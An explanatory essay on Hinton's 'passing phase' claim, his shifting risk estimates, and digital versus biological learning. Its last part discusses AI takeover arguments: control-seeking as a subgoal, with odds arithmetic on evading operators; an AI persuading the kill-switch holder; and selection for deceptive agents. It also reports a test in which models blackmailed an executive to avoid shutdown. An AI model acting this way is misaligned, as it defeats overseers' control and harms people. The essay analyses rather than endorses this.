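# Geoffrey Hinton's claim that humanity may be "a passing phase" in the evolution of intelligence

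## What Hinton said in 2023, and what he has said since

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who studies neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current artificial intelligence. For this research he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In May 2023, days after his departure from Google became public, he told a conference audience it was "quite conceivable" that humanity is "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", to be followed by digital minds.

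The idea raises three questions that need different kinds of evidence: whether digital minds will surpass human ones, whether they will then replace us as the leading form of intelligence, and whether that would be bad. This replacement is called succession, and people might or might not survive it. Hinton expects machines to become far more intelligent than we are, and he has said that a takeover would be bad for everyone. He has been less consistent about whether it will happen. He first called it a possibility, had a "best guess" by the autumn of 2023, and later settled on a probability of 10 to 20%, though the outcome he applies that figure to varies from one interview to the next.

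### Neural networks, weights and backpropagation

Hinton did his pioneering work on neural networks at the University of Toronto and joined Google in 2013, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025). He is best known for studying how neural networks learn.

A neural network does a lot of simple arithmetic in layers. Each unit multiplies several input numbers by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to units in the next layer. The weights are adjustable and hold everything the network has learned. A new network has random weights, so it produces nonsense.

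Training consists of changing the weights. For example, a unit with a single weight of 3 turns an input of 2 into an output of 6. If the right answer was 10, the error, measured as half the square of the gap, is ½ × (10 − 6)² = 8. Calculus gives the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes, which is −(10 − 6) × 2 = −8. The rate is negative, so a larger weight would make the error smaller. The training program therefore raises the weight by a small fraction of the rate's size, say a tenth, from 3 to 3.8. The output is now 7.6, which is closer to 10.

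In a network with many layers this gets harder, because a weight near the input affects the final error only through the units that come after it. Backpropagation handles this by starting from the error at the output and working backwards one layer at a time, multiplying the rates of change as it goes, until it has calculated how each weight should change. A single backward sweep covers all the weights, which is why it is practical to train networks with billions of them.

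Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams wrote the 1986 paper that made backpropagation famous, though Hinton was not the method's sole inventor. In the same year, he proposed a way for a network to predict the next word in a sequence. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* describes this as the foundation of today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

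### The exchange at EmTech Digital

Hinton made the "passing phase" remark in a half-hour session at EmTech Digital, a conference run by the magazine MIT Technology Review. The programme entry, *The Future of Intelligence* (2023), dates the session to 3 May 2023, two days after The New York Times published an interview in which he set out his worries about AI.

When Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at the magazine, asked Hinton for the worst case he thought conceivable, Hinton answered that humanity might be a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. Naming a worst case does not imply that it is likely. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, a write-up for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Brown keeps this framing by introducing the remark with "at worst".

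Hinton then gave a very short history of intelligence. He said that digital intelligence, his term for a learned model that runs identically on any suitable computer, could not have evolved directly because it needs too much energy and careful manufacturing. Biological intelligence had to evolve first and then build it. Digital intelligence then absorbs what people have written and later starts to get direct experience of the world. Later in 2023, he added that models could learn much faster if they manipulated physical things.

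Hinton said the machines might let people stay for a time because someone has to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not". This is the only step in his account at which people disappear, and he hedged it twice in one sentence. The remark doesn't explain how machines that learn faster than we do would come to decide whether to keep us. Hinton had spent part of the session on how that might happen, arguing that an AI would seek control because control helps with almost any other goal, and the remark depends entirely on that argument.

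The last step in Hinton's argument is that a digital intelligence can survive the failure of its hardware. Its weights are only numbers, so anyone with a stored copy can start it again on another machine that can run the same instructions. A brain can't be restored this way, because what a person has learned is held in connections that work only in that person's head. Brown quotes Hinton as saying, "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us." This immortality still depends on a surviving copy, a working computer and electricity from power stations.

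Taken strictly, humanity could be a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence and people could still be alive and well, just no longer the most intelligent things on the planet. Hinton's remark about power stations goes further and describes a future in which people are no longer needed. He did not present either outcome as settled. He told the audience that he had no simple solution and wanted people to think hard about whether one exists. He took some hope from the fact that a takeover would be bad for every country, which gives rivals a reason to cooperate.

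### What had changed his mind

For most of his career Hinton thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain. By the spring of 2023 he no longer did, and jokes had something to do with it. PaLM, a language model that Google had announced in 2022, "could actually explain why a joke was funny", he told the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li in a public conversation later in 2023, which Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* reports. To explain a joke one has to work out what the listener expected and how the punchline upsets it, and Hinton took success at this as a sign that the model understood what it had read. (Telling jokes was another matter. He thought AI was still terrible at it.)

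GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, supported the same conclusion. At EmTech, Hinton said that such models were starting to do commonsense reasoning, and that they knew about a thousand times as much as a person while having far fewer connections than a brain. The thousand is a figure of speech, since there is no unit for how much a person knows. But the comparison suggested that backpropagation might pack knowledge into connections better than whatever method the brain uses. Hinton had not believed this before.

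He was also struck by how easily digital models share what they learn, and told Li of this realisation: "That was the moment I realised that we were history." Identical copies can run on different computers and pool their learning, so all of them soon have what any one copy picks up. People have to explain things to one another in sentences, which Hinton compared to swapping bytes where the models swap gigabytes.

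These are all reasons to think that digital intelligence may surpass ours, but they aren't evidence that it would push us aside. Concluding that "we were history" skips that step. In the same conversation, Hinton supplied part of the missing argument. He said that if things more intelligent than us want control, we won't be able to stop them, so we have to stop them from wanting it. The outcome then depends on what the machines want, which we can't learn from the evidence about jokes and gigabytes.

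### From "conceivable" to "best guess"

On 27 October 2023, Hinton gave a lecture in the University of Toronto's Convocation Hall titled "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?" This time nobody had asked him for a worst case. The university's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* quotes him as saying of the machines, "My guess is that they will take over." He expected them to be much more intelligent than people ever were, and he thought humanity was likely "just a passing stage". He added, "That's my best guess and I hope I'm wrong."

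This is a much stronger claim than the one in May. An outcome can be conceivable at odds of one in a thousand, but a best guess on a question with two answers is the one the speaker thinks more likely. So by the autumn of 2023 Hinton was putting the chance of a takeover above one half, though he gave no number.

A takeover need not kill anyone, and that autumn Hinton also described a future in which people survive but have little say. He told Li that the best we could hope for was that AI would keep humans as a kind of amusing toy, much as the Greek gods meddled with mortals for fun. Jennifer Nagel, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, suggested a kinder version during questions after the Convocation Hall lecture. She pointed out that a person can interest someone cleverer by knowing something the other doesn't, and wondered whether the best artificial minds might side with us for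 that reason.

Hinton also spoke as if the outcome was still open. He advised the students in the hall to work on AI safety. Three days earlier, he and 23 other experts, including his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, had released a paper that called on governments and large technology firms to act, in part by putting a third of their AI research budgets into safety. His best guess makes most sense as a prediction of what would happen if nobody changed course.

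### What the percentages measure

People now associate Hinton with the figure of 10 to 20%. The number has barely changed, but the claim attached to it has. He gave the figure on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024, soon after the Nobel Prize. Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024) reported the interview as a warning about human extinction within three decades, and then, a paragraph later, as a 10 to 20% chance of catastrophic consequences for humanity. These are different events, since a catastrophe could kill a tenth of the world's people without causing extinction.

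In April 2025 Hinton gave the same figure for a third event, telling CBS that there was "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over", according to Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. He specified no time frame and called the number a "wild guess". He was prepared to stand behind only a much weaker claim, that the probability of a takeover is "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", and he said nearly all experts could agree on that.

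This is hard to reconcile with what Hinton said at Convocation Hall. The CBS figure was for takeover itself, so the difference can't be explained by saying that takeover is likely but extinction after it is not. Hinton had given a better explanation in June 2024, in a question session with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that his own estimate of the existential risk was above 50%, but that he quoted 10 to 20% to take into account the opinions of people who worried less. If so, the lower number reflects his colleagues' opinions more than a change in his own, and it shouldn't be counted as an independent opinion alongside theirs.

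*Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), a Digital Watch session summary from July 2025, gives a different estimate, a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years.

Hinton has since shortened his estimate of how far off the danger is. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), which cites a BBC report. The BBC programme Newsnight asked Hinton about an estimate of this size on 9 September. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he said that 10% was not unreasonable, that it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1%, and that nobody knows how to calculate such a number. He said he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years off, later 10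 to 20, and now thought it might be ten years or less.

In 2024, Hinton put the risk at 10 to 20% within three decades. His later estimate of 10% within one decade is considerably more alarming, even though the percentage is similar, because it places the risk much sooner.

### The interviews of October and November 2026

The Guardian published an interview with Hinton on 13 October 2026, soon after Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had attacked his predictions. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, gives the disputed estimate as a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything specific, and that you do not get on a bus if you hear it has a 10% chance of crashing.

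The bus analogy is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't support Hinton's 2023 claim. Even a 1% chance of a crash would be reason enough to stay off a bus, and at 10% the passengers would still most likely arrive. If Hinton's odds of extinction are 10 to 20%, survival is the likelier outcome by at least four to one. Someone can find that risk intolerable, as he does, without thinking that humanity will probably die out.

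Eight days later, El País published *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), whose headline quotes him as saying that he is not a doomer and that there is "a 1% chance it will destroy us". The figure seems at odds with his other statements, but the headline specifies no period and does not make clear whether 1% was his own estimate or the lowest that any sensible person could give. The second reading fits his record better. He had used 1% as a floor on CBS, and only six weeks before the El País article he had told Newsnight that so low an estimate would be foolish. Still, this is an inference from other interviews, and he may have meant 1% as his own estimate. Until the context is clear, the 1% is poor evidence that his estimate has fallen.

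Hinton still seemed worried in his other remarks that autumn. ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026) reports that he said in Arona, on Tenerife, on 19 October that a time will come when people do not understand things that AI asserts, just as rats do not understand prime numbers. He was claiming that AI will surpass us, and he gave no percentage. In early November, TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* reported that he wondered whether people should ever have developed AI. His remark closest to the "passing phase" is that if human history were a day, we would probably be in its last second. The source is only a headline, that of Jorge (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel y "padre" de la IA*, from 24 November, and it is unclear when Hinton said it.

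Hinton gave his fullest later statement to Channel 4 News, in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026). When Siobhan Kennedy asked him whether AI might really rise up and exterminate mankind, he answered, "I think there is a significant chance of that," this time without giving a number or a date. He said a superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, "could easily get rid of us" if it saw us as an obstacle to its goals. But he also said that people could still do a lot to prevent this, and he complained that far too little effort was going into how they might "share the planet" with such a system. In May 2023 he had said that AI might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, but maybe not after that.

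## How digital and biological learning compare, in theory and in measurement

Hinton bases his view that digital minds will surpass ours on a comparison between digital and biological learning. He set it out in "Two Paths to Intelligence", a public lecture at Cambridge on 25 May 2023, three weeks after EmTech. His strongest argument is that identical digital models can share what they learn vastly faster than people can. He offered much less evidence that a digital model learns more than a person would from the same experience, and later measurements don't show it either.

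### The argument of "Two Paths to Intelligence"

The university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which helped to organise the lecture, gives Hinton's abstract in *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Hinton began with computer engineers' assumption that a program must do exactly the same thing on every machine that runs it. This requires precise manufacturing and a lot of energy, because the circuits need enough power to keep every 1 distinct from a 0. It also means that anyone can copy a model's weights to a second computer and get the same model.

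A machine that learns could do without this rule. In an analog circuit, the input can be a voltage and the weight can be how easily a component lets current through. The current is then the product of the two, and currents that meet on one wire add up, so the circuit can do the arithmetic of a neural network using very little energy. But no two such components behave quite alike. The circuit learns weights that suit its own components, and the same weights would give different answers in another circuit. When the hardware fails, what it learned is lost. Hinton calls this mortal computation, and he thinks brains work this way.

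A mortal machine can pass on its knowledge only if another machine learns to imitate it. AI researchers call this distillation, and they do it by training one network to match another's outputs. Those outputs hold more information than a list of right answers. Given a photo of a fox, a network might put the chance of a fox at 90%, a dog at 9% and a lorry at almost nothing. A second network that learns to match these numbers also learns that foxes look more like dogs than like lorries. People do something similar when they teach, but only a few words at a time, and Hinton called education "a slow and painful process".

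Digital copies of a model can share what they learn without teaching each other. Suppose the same weight has a value of 3 in two copies. Training on a medical text would raise it by 0.8 in one copy, and training on a legal text would raise it by 0.2 in the other. The training program averages the two changes, sets the weight to 3.5 in both copies, and does the same for all the other weights. Each copy has then learned something from both texts. This works only because the copies are identical, so a given weight does the same job in each. Brains can't share learning this way because two brains have no matching connections to average.

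Backpropagation also favours digital hardware, because it requires an exact model of how each unit responds to its inputs. A digital computer can calculate these responses, but nobody has an exact model of an analog circuit's quirks. Hinton described a learning method that doesn't need one, but conceded that backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for analog hardware. He concluded that large-scale digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biology and might soon be much more intelligent than us.

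### What the digital path costs in energy

*Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) puts the power needed to move data between a processor and separate memory chips at nearly 100 times that needed for the arithmetic itself. A brain stores its connection strengths where it uses them, so it avoids most of this data movement.

They also cite a figure of 1,287 megawatt hours for training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, which comes to about 14 megawatt hours over 80 years. Training GPT-3 therefore took about as much energy as 90 brains use in a lifetime. That is a lot for a model much weaker than today's, but OpenAI had to pay it only once. Every copy of GPT-3 starts with everything the model learned, and each of those 90 people has to start from nothing. (Running the copies costs extra.)

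### How long it would take to say a trillion weights

Digital models can share what they have learned far faster than people can. A model with a trillion weights, each a 16-bit number, is a file of 16 trillion bits. A person speaking at about 39 bits a second would have to talk without a pause for about 13,000 years to convey it. A computer with a gigabit connection could send it in about four and a half hours.

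The rate of speech comes from a study of 17 languages, explained in *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* from CNRS, France's national research organisation. A syllable carries 5 bits if it is one of 32 equally likely syllables, and 8 bits if it is one of 256. Syllables in the 17 languages carry between 5 and 8 bits, and speech tends to be faster where they carry less, so all the languages convey about 39 bits a second. Reading is only a few times faster than listening, so it would still take thousands of years.

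The other input, 16 bits per weight, is too high, because a model can't fill all that space with content. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much it can hold. They trained small models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so a model could predict a string only if it had memorised it. Each string had 64 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write). Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits, so a string held 704 bits. They then calculated how many bits a model saved when they used its predictions to compress the strings. As they added more strings, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

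At 3.6 bits per weight, conveying the contents of a trillion weights by speech would take about 2,900 years. The 3.6-bit figure is less certain than the rate of speech. The models in the random-string test had at most 20 million weights, so applying the result to a trillion means extrapolating by a factor of 50,000. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites the estimate alongside an earlier one of about 2 bits, which came from models that learned invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar test with random labels that gave only about 0.8 bits. Hinton's point still holds at these lower figures, because speech would take about 1,600 or 650 years, far longer than a human lifetime.

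A bigger problem is that stored bits aren't the same as knowledge. The rule for adding two numbers takes up far fewer bits than a page of useless random digits, yet it can be used to answer any number of questions. Morris and colleagues separate memorising particular examples from learning general patterns. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised passages until they reached capacity. With more text than that, memorisation fell and the models began to generalise. The figure of 3.6 bits per weight therefore measures storage capacity, and two models with the same amount of stored content could differ enormously in the general patterns they have learned.

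A teacher also doesn't have to transmit a whole mind. A physics teacher can state Newton's second law in one sentence because the class already knows roughly what force and mass are. The 2,900-year figure therefore overstates how far behind people are at passing on useful ideas. But surgeons and chess masters also know a lot that they can't put into words, and weight sharing would pass that on too.

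### What 10,000 copies gain by sharing

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, the abstract of a November talk at MIT, Hinton (2023) said that chatbots can learn "thousands of times more than any one person" because copies share what they learn. He has used the example of 10,000 copies that each read different things and so together see 10,000 times as much data as one copy. The amount of data follows from multiplication, but this doesn't show that the copies learn 10,000 times as fast.

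In one step, a training program normally works out the weight changes for a batch of examples, averages them, and updates the weights once. Ten thousand copies that read one example each and average their changes do the same thing as a single copy with a batch of 10,000. The average works like an opinion poll. A poll of ten people is mostly noise, but a poll of 10,000 is already quite accurate, so asking another 10,000 hardly changes the result.

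McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula for the number of steps a model needs to reach a given level of performance:

steps needed = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

Here B is the batch size and S_min is the minimum number of steps training needs, even with an enormous batch. B_crit is the critical batch size, at which training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data. Increasing the batch size beyond B_crit saves little time.

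Suppose B_crit is 1,000 examples. A batch of 1,000 needs 2 × S_min steps and a batch of 10,000 needs 1.1 × S_min, so ten times as many copies train only about 1.8 times as fast and use 5.5 times as much data. Going from one copy to 10,000 makes training about 910 times faster, rather than 10,000 times. The formula limits how much time sharing saves, but not how much data the copies see, and a company with plenty of text and a deadline may accept the waste.

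For current language models the critical batch size is larger than in this example. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it directly on two models called OLMo, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They took saved versions from different points in training, continued each with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that did about as well as the smaller ones. This limit was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. If each copy reads one document at a time, some 4,000 copies can pool their learning with almost no waste. (This is a stricter limit than B_crit in the formula, so the two numbers aren't interchangeable.)

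The OLMo models are small by today's standards, which may not matter much because Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Power Lines* that the critical batch size doesn't depend on the size of the model. It grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data, so four times the data would allow twice as many copies. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, found the same pattern with a different formula. The training method matters too, since *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that models trained with a newer method, Muon, kept improving as batches grew, while those trained with the standard method, AdamW, did not. The experiments included batches that grew to 75 million tokens, or about 18,000 documents of the OLMo size, so Hinton's 10,000 copies are within the range researchers use.

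The 2018 formula, in its simple form, implies that larger batches always need more data to reach the same level of performance. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that this holds early in training but reverses later, at least under a now common schedule that keeps the size of the weight changes constant for most of the run. Where the reversal occurs, the formula underestimates the benefit of sharing. The 1.8-fold figure therefore illustrates diminishing returns but is a poor prediction for any particular model.

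### What GPT-4 knew per connection

Hinton said that GPT-4 knew about 1,000 times as much as a person. He also said it had about a hundredth as many connections as a brain, roughly one trillion against 100 trillion. The trillion was an estimate, because OpenAI did not publish the model's size. By these figures, GPT-4 held 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a brain does.

The claim that GPT-4 knows a thousand times as much as a person is hard to believe if "knowing" means storing bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, a trillion weights hold 3.6 trillion bits. A person with a thousandth of that would have 3.6 billion, or one bit for every 28,000 connections in the brain. If each connection held just one bit, the person would store 28 times as much as GPT-4. A lot of what a brain stores would never come up in a quiz, such as how to climb stairs or what a friend's voice sounds like.

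The comparison makes more sense if knowing means being able to answer questions about what people have written down. GPT-4 could do that across far more subjects than any one person, but language models are also trained on far more text than a person reads. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or around 11 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.6 billion words in 60 years, so the model was trained on some 4,000 times as much text. If GPT-4 was trained on a similar amount and ended up knowing 1,000 times as much as a person, it learned less from each word than a person does.

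Hinton still has a good point about storage. A person has an enormous number of connections but lives for only about two and a half billion seconds. A language model has fewer connections and learns from vastly more text. Backpropagation may be better than the brain at storing a lot of text in relatively few connections, while the brain may still be better at learning from a few examples.

### Huszár's objections

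Ferenc Huszár, who studies machine learning at Cambridge, made two objections that same month. One was that sharing what copies learn helps little if each copy learns little from each experience. Ten thousand copies can make up for slow learning when there is plenty to read, but not when examples are rare, as with a new disease or a one-of-a-kind machine.

Recent work has improved how much models learn from a fixed amount of text, mostly by training on it repeatedly. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models on a fixed set of a billion tokens and tested how well they predicted unseen text. With a batch of 512 sequences, close to normal practice, a model with 1.5 billion weights did best after 8 passes through the data. Its perplexity was then about 23, meaning its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 23 equally likely tokens. With a batch of 64 and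 some other changes, it kept improving for 32 passes and reached a perplexity of 19. The smallest model, with 153 million weights, kept improving for 240 passes. This is real progress, but the models still needed more passes than most students need to learn from a textbook.

Min's results also show that learning more from each example can conflict with sharing the learning among many copies. When text was scarce, models learned more from it with smaller batches, but a small batch has too few examples to use most of Hinton's 10,000 copies. The training steps must also run one after another, so adding computers can't make up for the lost time. By Min's extrapolation, a model with 70 billion weights could need over 20 years to learn nearly all it can from 10 trillion tokens this way.

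Language models do learn from a few examples in one sense. A chatbot that gets three worked problems in a prompt will often solve the fourth in the same style. But the examples don't change the model's weights, so what it learned is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it.

Hinton's picture, in which all copies soon have what any one of them picks up, describes training. Once a company has released a chatbot, the copies ordinarily run with fixed weights, and nothing averages what they learn from their separate users. The company can train the next version on records of conversations, or let copies leave written notes for one another. The notes are closer to human teaching than to weight sharing, although a computer reads them much faster than a person would. Researchers are working on continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights without losing what it already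 knew, but training on new material tends to damage old knowledge. Until they solve this, deployed copies can pool their experience in shared weights only when a company trains a new version.

Huszár's other objection was that our failure to find a good learning method for analog hardware does not show that none exists. This seems right, and the brain is a strong reason to think one does, since it runs on about 20 watts and lets a child learn a new word from a few examples. Hinton was careful on this point in his abstract, where he compared backpropagation only with the methods "yet found". Decades of failed searching, much of it his own, are some evidence that the method is hard to find. They are little evidence of how good it would be, so they can't show that digital learning is better in principle.

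### Whether general intelligence needs mortal computation

Ororbia and Friston draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same distinction. They argue that AI with the full range of human abilities may need mortal computation, even if engineers don't give up the immortal kind entirely. This is partly because of energy, but they also think intelligent behaviour is closely tied to the effort to stay in existence. An animal has to find food and keep its body working in surroundings that could kill it, which requires predicting the effects of its actions. They build on Friston's free energy principle, a theory that living things persist by reducing the mismatch between what they expect and what they sense.

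Their case is theoretical and includes no experiment in which a mortal system does something a digital one can't. The energy figures show that digital intelligence uses a lot of power, as Hinton agrees, but not that there is a limit to what it can do. It is also unclear why the hardware has to be mortal. Engineers could give a digital system a robot body and the job of maintaining it, and still keep a copy of the weights.

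If Ororbia and Friston are right, though, the most capable machines would lack the advantages that most impressed Hinton. Each would have to learn for itself and teach the others slowly, as we do. Their designers would also have built them to keep themselves going, which is close to what Hinton fears.

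## From smarter machines to human replacement: the argument and the tests

A machine could learn far more than any person and still do what people tell it to. To get from smarter machines to human replacement, Hinton needs further premises, and he has supplied most of them piecemeal in talks and interviews. Put in order, his argument runs:

1. Digital minds become more intelligent than people.
2. Someone lets them set their own subgoals, meaning intermediate aims that help to achieve another goal.
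3. Gaining control is a useful subgoal for almost any goal.
4. A much more intelligent agent can manipulate the people who try to restrain it.
5. Machines eventually need no human labour.

The first four premises, if true, make it likely that people lose control. They don't imply that anyone dies, since machines that ran the world might ignore us or look after us. Extinction also requires the fifth premise, because machines that killed the people who maintain them would soon stop working. The machines would also need a reason to get rid of us, or at least be indifferent enough that we die as a side effect, and the list includes neither condition.

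Extinction caused by AI must therefore be less likely than loss of control. Hinton has put the probability of both at 10 to 20%, which makes sense only if loss of control would almost always lead to extinction.

### Why control would be useful

Hinton explains subgoals with the example of a traveller who has to get to an airport before reaching America (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). He added that an intelligent agent would work out for itself that it has to stay in existence to achieve anything else. He also called control a "very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals" in a New Yorker profile by Rothman (2023), *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*. In 2023 he worried that someone would sooner or later let machines set their own subgoals. Developers now do this routinely, since an AI agent has to break a long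 task into steps.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and guard its goals against change. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Even if nobody programmed it to protect itself, the robot would try to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't play chess while off.

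In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same few intermediate ones. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, as long as checking had no downside for the agent.

The strength of this reason depends on the odds. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of finishing a job if nobody interferes, and a 10% chance of being stopped by its operators first. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If it could make sure that nobody stopped it, this would rise to 90%, whatever the job was. But if there were a 30% chance that the operators would notice the attempt and shut the system down, its chance of success would fall to 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. In this example, trying to grab control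 improves the system's chances only if the operators would notice less than 10% of the time.

So a weak system may have good reason to cooperate, and its good behaviour is poor evidence of how a stronger system with better odds would behave. The example also assumes that the system's only goal is to do the job. If obeying its operators were also a goal, nine percentage points might not be enough reason to disobey them.

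### Whether machines need a wish to dominate

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, thinks that fears of a takeover confuse intelligence with ambition. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that intelligence helps an animal survive but doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. In their view, we associate the two because we descend from violent primates among whom clever individuals rose to the top. Female Asian elephants are also very intelligent, but they live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy. LeCun and Zador argued that AI has no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection, so it can serve whatever goals people give it.

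Hinton had conceded much of this by 2023. When Heaven suggested at EmTech that machines would need motives of their own, Hinton called it "a very good point", according to an automatic transcript, Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*. He said that evolution gave people goals they find very hard to turn off, and that people who do turn them off don't last. His example was the Shakers, a sect that didn't believe in sex. He agreed that digital intelligences have no such built-in goals, and that all might be fine if we can give them the right ones. But he replied that an AI able to set subgoals would quickly find that control helps it achieve its goals.

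This is a good answer to the claim about instincts, since the chess robot has no wish to dominate anyone. But it doesn't answer LeCun's other claim, that people will choose the goals. In a conversation published as LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he said that AI systems may become better researchers than we are and "we will still be their boss", much as a professor directs brilliant students. The comparison assumes that people can stay in charge of systems smarter than they are, which Hinton disputes. Students accept direction partly because they want a degree and the university can expel them.

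Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further than LeCun and rejects instrumental convergence itself. He argues that values come from living things' need to sustain themselves, whereas a language model produces text for people and takes its goals from their prompts. He also argues that no machine could compute the complete utility function that Omohundro's agents maximise, which scores every possible outcome, because just 300 yes-or-no facts can combine in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe.

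That is a strong objection to a perfect maximiser. But people can't compute such a function either, and many still notice that money and power help with most things. A goal that comes from a prompt is also a goal while the agent is working on it.

### Why Hinton distrusts the off switch

Hinton's case that machines seeking control would get it rests largely on persuasion. At EmTech, he compared us to a two-year-old whose parent asks whether it wants peas or cauliflower, and who doesn't realise it could have neither. He told Zhao that a kill switch would fail for the same reason. A much smarter AI would explain to the person in charge of the switch that, without the AI, the electricity would stop and the world would starve.

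Even a brilliantly persuasive AI has to reach someone who will listen and can act alone. A company could require several people to agree before anyone disabled the switch, and could choose people who never talk to the AI. These precautions would help, but less so once hospitals and power grids relied on the system, because the warning about starvation could then be true and therefore more persuasive.

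### Competition between companies and between AIs

Hinton has a separate argument that doesn't depend on an AI working out that control is useful. He made it at a conference in New York in May 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. Hinton said that competition between bands of chimps made our ancestors loyal to their own group and extremely nasty to others. Companies now compete to make the smartest AI that can do the most things, and he expects this to produce "things that aren't nice beings towards us".

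Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had worked out a more detailed version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more successfully than others. AI can meet all three, because companies adapt models to different jobs, copy the designs that do well and abandon the rest.

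For example, one company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. It will tend to make more money, so other companies will copy it. Over many generations, which might take minutes each, Hendrycks expects the most influential agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and largely indifferent to people. A few careful developers can't prevent this if less careful ones outcompete them.

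Hendrycks offers a reason why unkind AI would do better, whereas Hinton's argument about a race for intelligence explains only why companies might neglect kindness. In Hendrycks's example, the agent does better because it has fewer scruples. It is hard to know how often that happens in a real market, since customers don't want an agent that cheats them, and fines can make crime unprofitable.

A common reply is that people do the selecting. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, which discusses Hendrycks, compares AI development to domestication. Breeders made dogs friendlier than wolves by deciding which animals had puppies, and developers can likewise keep the models that behave well.

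This seems right about much of what companies do now. But breeders can select only for behaviour they can see, so a model that behaves well only during tests would pass. People have also bred dogs to fight, and armies may want AI that fights. The comparison fails altogether if AI systems take over developing new ones, which is the stage that worries Hendrycks most.

### What models have done in tests

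Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the best-known test of whether models already act to protect themselves, put 16 models from several developers through simulated office scenarios. In one, a model managing email at a fictional company read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

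Hinton overstated this result when he described it to Zhao as an AI that "spontaneously" decides on blackmail. The researchers had given the model a goal, put the affair and the threat close together, and left it few options besides blackmail and failure. The rates show what models did in that situation and can't be used to estimate how often it would come up.

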